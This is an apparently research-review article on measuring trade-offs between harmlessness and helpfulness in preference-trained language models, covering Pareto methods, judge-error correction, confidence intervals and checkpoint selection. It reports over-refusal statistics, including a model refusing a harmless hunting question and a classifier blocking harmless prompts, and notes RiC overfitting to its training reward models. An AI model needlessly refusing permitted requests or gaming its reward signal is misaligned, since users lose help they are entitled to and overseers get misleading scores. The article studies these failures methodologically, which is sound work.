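In Gu and colleagues' main experiment, reward models scored a public dataset of 160,000 responses for harmlessness and helpfulness. Their method, ParetoHqD, keeps the responses that no other response dominates, plus some that come close, to get enough data. For each weighting of the two objectives, it draws a line from the best scores in the dataset towards a compromise that reflects the weighting, then fine-tunes a copy of Llama-2-7B on the 100 responses closest to that line. A second stage adds 50 responses that the newly trained models generated.

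The researchers also checked for collapsed responses, which they defined as those that had fewer than five words or repeated a short phrase more than three times. By this definition, 18.6% of the original Llama model's responses were collapsed.

| Method | Collapsed (%) | GPU-hours | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF (one model per weight) | 35.4 | 2,273 | 0.378 |
| Rewarded Soups (averages parameters) | 31.3 | 924 | 0.361 |
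| MOD (blends word predictions) | 49.7 | 924 | 0.355 |
| MODPO (DPO adapted to several goals) | 14.0 | 514 | 0.507 |
| RiC (target scores in the prompt) | 41.9 | 132 | 0.633 |
| ParetoHqD | 7.0 | 56 | 0.753 |

RiC had the second-highest hypervolume even though 42% of its responses were collapsed. Someone who compared only hypervolumes would prefer it to MODPO, whose responses collapsed a third as often. The rule for detecting collapse is crude and also flags short but adequate answers, but the examples include one response that just repeats "What?" many times.

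MORLHF and MODPO covered five weights, while the other methods covered 11, which slightly favors the other methods. On the straight line between the two invented specialists, five evenly spaced points have a hypervolume of 0.710 and 11 have 0.722. A difference of 0.012 would not explain the gaps in the table.

In Gu and colleagues' ablation, most of the reduction in collapsed responses came from fine-tuning on a few high-scoring examples. Fine-tuning on the full dataset produced 35.7% collapsed responses, compared with 6.7% for the 100 examples with the highest weighted sum and 6.1% for examples chosen with ParetoHqD's lines. Gu and colleagues blame the collapse on weighted sums, which can give the same total to examples with opposite strengths and so train the model on conflicting patterns, but their results suggest that this is not the main cause.

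### RACO and conflicting gradients

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) work directly with preference pairs. Their method, RACO, gives each goal its own DPO loss. One of their datasets has 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. For the quality goal, the chosen summary is the one people preferred, and for the conciseness goal it is the shorter one. In 60% of the pairs, people preferred the longer summary, so each summary in those pairs was chosen for one goal and rejected for the other.

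Minimising a weighted sum of the losses can raise one loss even when another step would lower both. Suppose the two losses have gradients (4, 1) and (−2, 1) and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the weighted gradient is (2.8, 1). A small step against this gradient lowers the first loss by about 12.2 times the step size and raises the second by about 4.6 times the step size. Decreasing only the second parameter would have lowered both.

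RACO adds a correction that favors the goal that is doing worst. A constant $c$ sets the correction's length as a fraction of the weighted gradient's length. With $c=0.8$, the step in this example lowers the losses by 4.8 and 0.7. RACO also caps each goal's coefficient in the correction at the weight the user gave that goal, because the correction can otherwise favor the less important goal too much.

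The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B at five weights. In both models, RACO's curve for quality and conciseness lay outside the curves of two other methods. One of those methods, a plain weighted sum of the DPO losses, is a good control because it differs from RACO only in lacking the conflict handling.

The scoring method limits what this result shows. Each goal's score is the average of $\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)\big)$ over held-out pairs. When the two goals disagree about a pair, its two scores add up to 1 whatever the model does, so any gain in the combined score must come from pairs on which the goals agree. RACO may have made the model more confident about these easy pairs without making it better at writing summaries that are both good and short.

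In the safety experiments, GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's written responses with those of the two other methods for four models. When helpfulness and harmlessness had equal weight in training, RACO won 47% to 71% of the time, with a win rate below half in three of the eight comparisons. When harmlessness had a high weight, RACO was slightly less harmless than the other methods but much more helpful, so it did not dominate them.

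### The worst-served preference

A method can have a large hypervolume and still give some users poor results. Lee and colleagues therefore also calculate, for each weight, the weighted score a method achieves when the user requests that weight. The lowest score is for the worst-served preference, and the preference gap is the highest score minus the lowest. During training, MAESTRO shifts its sampling towards weights on which the current model performs poorly.

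Each cell in the table shows the hypervolume, the worst-served score and the preference gap, averaged over five training runs. A lower preference gap is better. Bone Soups averages models trained on different mixtures of the goals, and Panacea builds the weight into the model's layers.

| Method | Harmless and helpful answers | Good and faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 / 0.29 / 2.03 | 0.92 / −0.27 / 1.96 |
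| Bone Soups | 9.48 / 0.41 / 2.00 | 1.47 / −0.18 / 2.26 |
| RiC | 6.60 / 0.02 / 2.16 | 1.32 / −0.24 / 1.32 |
| Panacea | 7.72 / 0.32 / 1.25 | 0.79 / −0.62 / 3.14 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 / 0.76 / 1.16 | 1.48 / −0.28 / 2.15 |

MAESTRO leads on all three measures for answers, but no method leads on all three for summaries. There, MAESTRO and Bone Soups have almost the same hypervolume, Bone Soups has the best worst-served score, and RiC has the smallest gap. The two goals hardly conflict in the summary task, so there was little frontier to trace.

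As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, a model can have a small gap by ignoring the user's preference. For example, one system might always score (0.7, 0.7), while another switches between the specialists at (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) according to the user's weight. Both have a worst-served score of 0.7. The first system has a gap of 0 and the second has a gap of 0.2, but the first is worse for everyone who doesn't weight the goals equally.

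Both measures also depend on where each reward model's scale starts. Adding 1 to all of one reward model's scores would not change any response, but it could change which preference counts as worst served.

### What reward scores leave unproved

These studies mostly score responses with reward models, and none reports separate rates of needless and missed refusals. ParetoHqD used the same models to select its training data and score its results. Lee and colleagues tested whether this kind of overlap affected scores by rescoring every method's answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but RiC's results collapsed, which suggests that RiC had overfitted to the reward models used in its training.

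Even with an accurate scorer, a model's average score doesn't show how often it fails. A model that scores 0.6 on every response has the same average as one that scores 0.65 on 90% of responses and 0.15 on the rest. If a response scoring below 0.2 is dangerous, their failure rates are 0% and 10%.

A harmlessness score also doesn't separate necessary refusals from needless ones. One of MAESTRO's test prompts asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. The model listed deer, ducks and other game when all the weight was on helpfulness, but refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. A better curve on these two scores could therefore include more needless refusals, and the studies do not establish that any method lowered B without also lowering H.

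### Dominance with many failure modes

Keeping every failure rate separate avoids these problems but makes dominance rarer. If two models have independent random scores, the chance that one dominates the other is 50% with two failure modes, 25% with three and 6% with five.

The number of models on the tested frontier grows accordingly. Let $E(n,k)$ be the expected number of non-dominated models among $n$ models with $k$ independent random scores and no ties. Sort the models from best to worst on one score. Only the models ahead of the $i$th model can dominate it, and they do so only if they also beat it on all the other scores. Its chance of being non-dominated is therefore its chance of being non-dominated among the top $i$ models on the remaining $k-1$ scores, which is $E(i,k-1)/i$. Adding up these chances gives:

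$$E(n,k)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{E(i,k-1)}{i},\qquad E(i,1)=1$$

For ten models and two failure modes, the sum is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + ⅒, or about 2.9.

| Failure modes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected non-dominated models out of ten | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.1 |

With five failure modes, a model with random scores has an 81% probability of being on the tested frontier. Real failure rates are not independent. Differences in general competence make one model more likely to dominate another, while opposed failures make this less likely. Still, a place on the frontier means little when a benchmark has many measures, and a developer can put almost any model there by adding a measure on which it does best.

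### What to report instead

The most useful result to report is a table of failure rates for every model and setting, with the number of prompts used to calculate each rate. Readers can then calculate any summary they want. A list of which models dominate which others adds the comparisons that hold however readers weight the different failures.

Hypervolume can't replace that list. Of the four invented models from the start, Birch has the highest individual hypervolume (0.774), followed by Cedar (0.680), Elm (0.679) and Ash (0.665). Cedar ranks second even though Birch dominates it.

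Choosing among the remaining models requires weighting the two kinds of error, and developers should set the weights before they see the results so that they can't pick weights that favor their own model. Let $k$ be the weight of one percentage point of missed refusals relative to one point of needless refusals. The weighted error is $B+k(100-H)$, which is $5+30k$ for Ash, $12+12k$ for Birch and $30+3k$ for Elm. Ash has the lowest weighted error when $k$ is below 0.39, Birch between 0.39 and 2, and Elm above 2.

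If one missed refusal is again as bad as 15 needless ones, $k$ is about 15/9, or 1.7, on the Arabic test set, and Birch is the best choice. In the service where one prompt in a thousand is harmful, $k$ is only about 0.015, which makes Ash the best choice.

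## How errors in the measured rates distort a trade-off

Measured failure rates depend on the labels and prompts used. In most studies so far, a language model judged each response, and the test set was a sample of the prompts users might send. Both the judging and the sampling add errors that can change which of two models seems to dominate.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, and the judge mislabels 10% of responses each way. The measured H is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, and the measured B is 14%. Sensitivity, $d'$, falls from 3.29 to 2.16 although the model is the same. The judge's errors move both rates towards 50% and shrink every difference in either rate between models by a fifth.

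Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend undoing this with a formula long used for imperfect medical tests:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Here $p$ is the refusal rate according to the judge and $\theta$ is the true rate. The judge correctly labels a share $q_1$ of true refusals and a share $q_0$ of non-refusals. In the example, (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 gives the true B of 5%.

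People have to label a calibration sample to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$. The formula requires the judge to do better than chance, so that $q_0+q_1$ exceeds 1, and to make errors at the same rates on the calibration sample as on the test set, though the two sets can contain different shares of refusals.

The second condition can fail even within one test set. In the Arabic audit, the judge's B was too low and its H too high. A judge with the same error rates on harmless and harmful prompts would instead push any two rates closer together. Unless sampling error explains the audit's result, the judge needs to be calibrated separately on each kind of prompt.

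The correction also adds uncertainty. If people label 100 refusals and 100 non-refusals and find the judge 90% accurate on each, a corrected B of 5% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, however many prompts the judge labels. Almost all of this error comes from uncertainty in $q_0$, because most responses to harmless prompts are not refusals. With 1,000 labelled non-refusals, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. The allocation rule that Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive would put about six non-refusals in this calibration sample for every refusal, and the reverse for H.

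When a judge finds no failures, correcting the measured rate for the judge's errors gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is, so estimating the true rate requires human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that recognized only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a commercial system and reported a failure rate of zero on one batch.

### When the judge's errors depend on the model

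Apart from sampling error, a judge can reverse the order of two models on either failure only if its error rates differ between them. Suppose a judge recognizes every refusal but also mistakes some heavily hedged answers for refusals. It does this on 2% of the old model's answers and 10% of the new model's, because the new model adds more warnings.

| Model | True B (%) | True H (%) | Measured B (%) | Measured H (%) |
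|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 15 | 85 | 16.7 | 85.3 |
| New | 10 | 90 | 19.0 | 91.0 |

The new model is better on both failure modes, but the measured rates show a trade-off. Correcting both models' measured rates with the old model's error rates would still give the new model a B of 17.3%. This distortion is a realistic danger because preference training often changes a model's style.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a larger reversal with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A Mistral judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points. Correcting each model's score with its own error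 rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points for the difference.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them. It put the correct model ahead but estimated a lead of 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting $q_0+q_1-1$ for each model, with its interval, and weakening the claim when this number is low or differs between the models.

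A judge can distort the measured trade-off even when its overall agreement with people is high. The judge in the invented example judges 97% of all responses correctly if there are equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a more consistent judge adds less random noise, which makes a small bias easier to mistake for a real difference.

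### Refusal phrases, old benchmarks and separate classifiers

Some researchers detect refusals by searching for stock phrases instead of using a judge model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. A response counted as a judged refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was one.

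| Model | Refusals by phrase matching (%) | Judged refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8 | 20.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0 | 11.5 |

GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway, while Opus 5 tends to refuse in conversational language. Phrase matching therefore makes GPT-5 mini look nearly five times as likely to refuse as Opus 5, but by the judges' count it is less than twice as likely. If training changes only how a model words its refusals, phrase matching can falsely show a change in how often it refuses. Xue and colleagues' attack success rates could have this error because they rely on refusal phrases.

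The judges were also biased. Jordan compared their shared verdicts with one person's labels on a sample weighted towards difficult cases. The verdicts matched the labels on 81 of 89 responses. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labelled the response a refusal and the person labelled it compliance. The invented example has the same kind of one-sided error.

Older tests of over-refusal are now too easy to reveal much difference between current models. The six models that Jordan tested refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts and at most 1.7% of those in two other sets, OKTest and CoCoNot. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% on the newer FalseReject. A model that refuses almost nothing on XSTest has little room to improve there, so a new training method can show a gain in H but hardly any in B.

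The refusal rate of a commercial product also combines decisions by different systems. A separate classifier can block a request before or during the response. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, which are meant to be harmless, the classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused 73.7% of the over-refusal. Halving the model's refusals would lower the total only from 23.6% to 20.5%, and training the model on different preference data would not change how often the classifier blocks requests.

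The classifier also affects results on harmful requests. Opus 5 itself refused 59.7% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, the lowest share of the six models, but the classifier had blocked another 34.6%. Researchers studying training should report the model's refusals and the classifier's blocks separately, while a customer choosing a product needs the total.

### Uncertainty from a limited number of prompts

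Even with perfect labels, a rate measured on a few hundred prompts is uncertain. The usual 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which works badly near 0% and 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts, the Wilson interval is:

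$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused one of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, a rate of 0.4%. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4% to 1.2%, but a refusal rate can't be negative. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.07% to 2.2%, so the true rate could be more than five times the measured one.

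This interval accounts only for chance in the choice of test prompts, not for errors by the judge or differences between training runs. It also treats the prompts as independent, although test sets often contain many variations on the same request. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked nine pairs of neighboring models on a leaderboard with 12,032 questions. The test was too small to reliably separate four of the pairs, or six after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject.

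### Showing that nothing got worse

To show an outward shift, a new model must have a lower rate of one failure than its control and no higher rate of the others. Researchers often test only for the improvement and report that changes in the other failures were "not significant", which may only mean that the test was too small to detect them.

Suppose H clearly rises and B goes up by 1.2 points on 250 harmless prompts, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to +4.0. That interval is compatible with no change in B, but also with a four-point rise, which would turn the improvement into a trade-off. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) makes the same point about intervals that contain zero, and requires researchers to fix a margin before seeing the data.

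In a non-inferiority test, the margin is the largest worsening that would not matter in practice. A new model passes only if the confidence bound on its worsening lies within the margin (*Beyond Point Estimates*, 2026). In this example, a one-sided test at the 5% level gives an upper bound of 3.6 points on the rise in B, so the model fails if the margin is two points.

The relative severity of the errors can guide the choice of margin. If one missed refusal is again as bad as 15 needless ones, a three-point gain in H is worth about five points of B on the Arabic test set, so a one-point margin would give up at most a fifth of that gain. In the service where one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the same gain is worth only 0.045 points of B, so a one-point margin would be far too large.

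Few researchers set a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none used a margin set in advance. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) requires its methods to be no worse on two measures at once, which is closer to what a trade-off requires. Its margin is the larger of a share of the reference method's gain and a multiple of the baseline's standard error. Using the standard error needs care, because a smaller test has a larger standard error and could therefore get a looser margin.

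Requiring a model to pass every test does not increase the risk of a false claim, but it makes success less likely. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing two and a 33% chance of passing five. The developer should also name in advance the failure the method is supposed to reduce. Otherwise, the developer has several chances to find an improvement and is more likely to find one that is due to chance.

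### Comparing models on the same prompts

Testing both models on the same prompts makes these comparisons more precise, because neither model gets an easier set. Suppose the old model refuses 120 of 1,000 harmless prompts and the new one refuses 100. If both models refuse the same 85 prompts, only the old model refuses 35 and only the new model refuses 15.

Treating the results as two separate samples gives a drop of 2.0 points with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.7. The paired interval is 0.6 to 3.4. McNemar's test uses only the 50 prompts on which the models disagree. A fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as 35 to 15 about 0.7% of the time. Across 40 pairs of models, Kotawala found that the usual unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as paired tests.

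The disagreement rate also determines how many prompts a non-inferiority test needs. If the models disagree on a share $p_d$ of prompts and the margin is $m$, then:

$$n\approx\frac{6.2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

With this many prompts, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of passing when the models' true rates are equal. With 5.2% disagreement and a margin of two percentage points, the test requires about 800 prompts, and halving the margin quadruples that number. Singh uses the same formula to test whether two models differ by less than $m$ in either direction, but that test has only about a 60% chance of passing.

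Developers should publish the disagreements between models along with the rates, because equal rates can hide large changes. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. Similarly, a refusal rate could stay at 10% while needless refusals move from chemistry questions to medical ones.

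### The best of many checkpoints

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true B of 15%, and a developer measures each on 500 harmless prompts. Each measurement has a standard error of 1.6 points. The lowest of 20 independent normal values is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the checkpoint with the lowest measured B will appear to have a B of about 12%, or a fifth fewer needless refusals than its true rate. Checkpoints tested on the same prompts tend to share errors, which weakens the effect. With a correlation of 0.75 between their measured rates, the lowest is on average about 1.5 points below the mean of the 20.

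Requiring a minimum score on the other failure mode gives a checkpoint a second way to benefit from luck. If a checkpoint's true H is 89%, it has about a 13% chance of scoring at least 90% on 1,254 harmful prompts. Among 20 independent checkpoints like this, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, they estimated that luck inflated the leading score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. To check their correction, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

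The simplest remedy is to choose a checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its failure rates on another. *PragReST* (2026) does this with a fixed selection rule and a newly generated selection set that shares no items with its test benchmarks. The set used for reporting has to cover both failures, since selection can make both rates look lower than they are.

Reusing the selection data is sometimes safe. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) considers a developer who picks the best checkpoint, trains it further and tests on the same data whether the update improved its accuracy. Luck inflated the old checkpoint's score, so the update has to beat an exaggerated baseline. The paper proves that, with an exact paired test, reuse keeps the risk of approving a useless update at the chosen level, provided that the developer fixed the further training before seeing the selection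 scores. However, reuse can make real improvements harder to confirm. If the selected model is the new one, the bias favors it instead.

Testing on fresh prompts does not remove the effect of luck in training. Suppose a recipe's true B varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five runs will on average be 1.2 points better than the recipe's mean. Tests on new prompts would show that this checkpoint is better, but another developer who used the same preference data should expect only the mean. Supporting a claim about the data therefore requires training both the new recipe and its control with several seeds and averaging all the runs for each.

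When two methods perform similarly, the choice of calibration data can change which one comes out ahead. Singh compared two ways of compressing a model across five random samples of calibration data, giving both methods the same sample each time. In five of eight comparisons, the better method depended on the sample.
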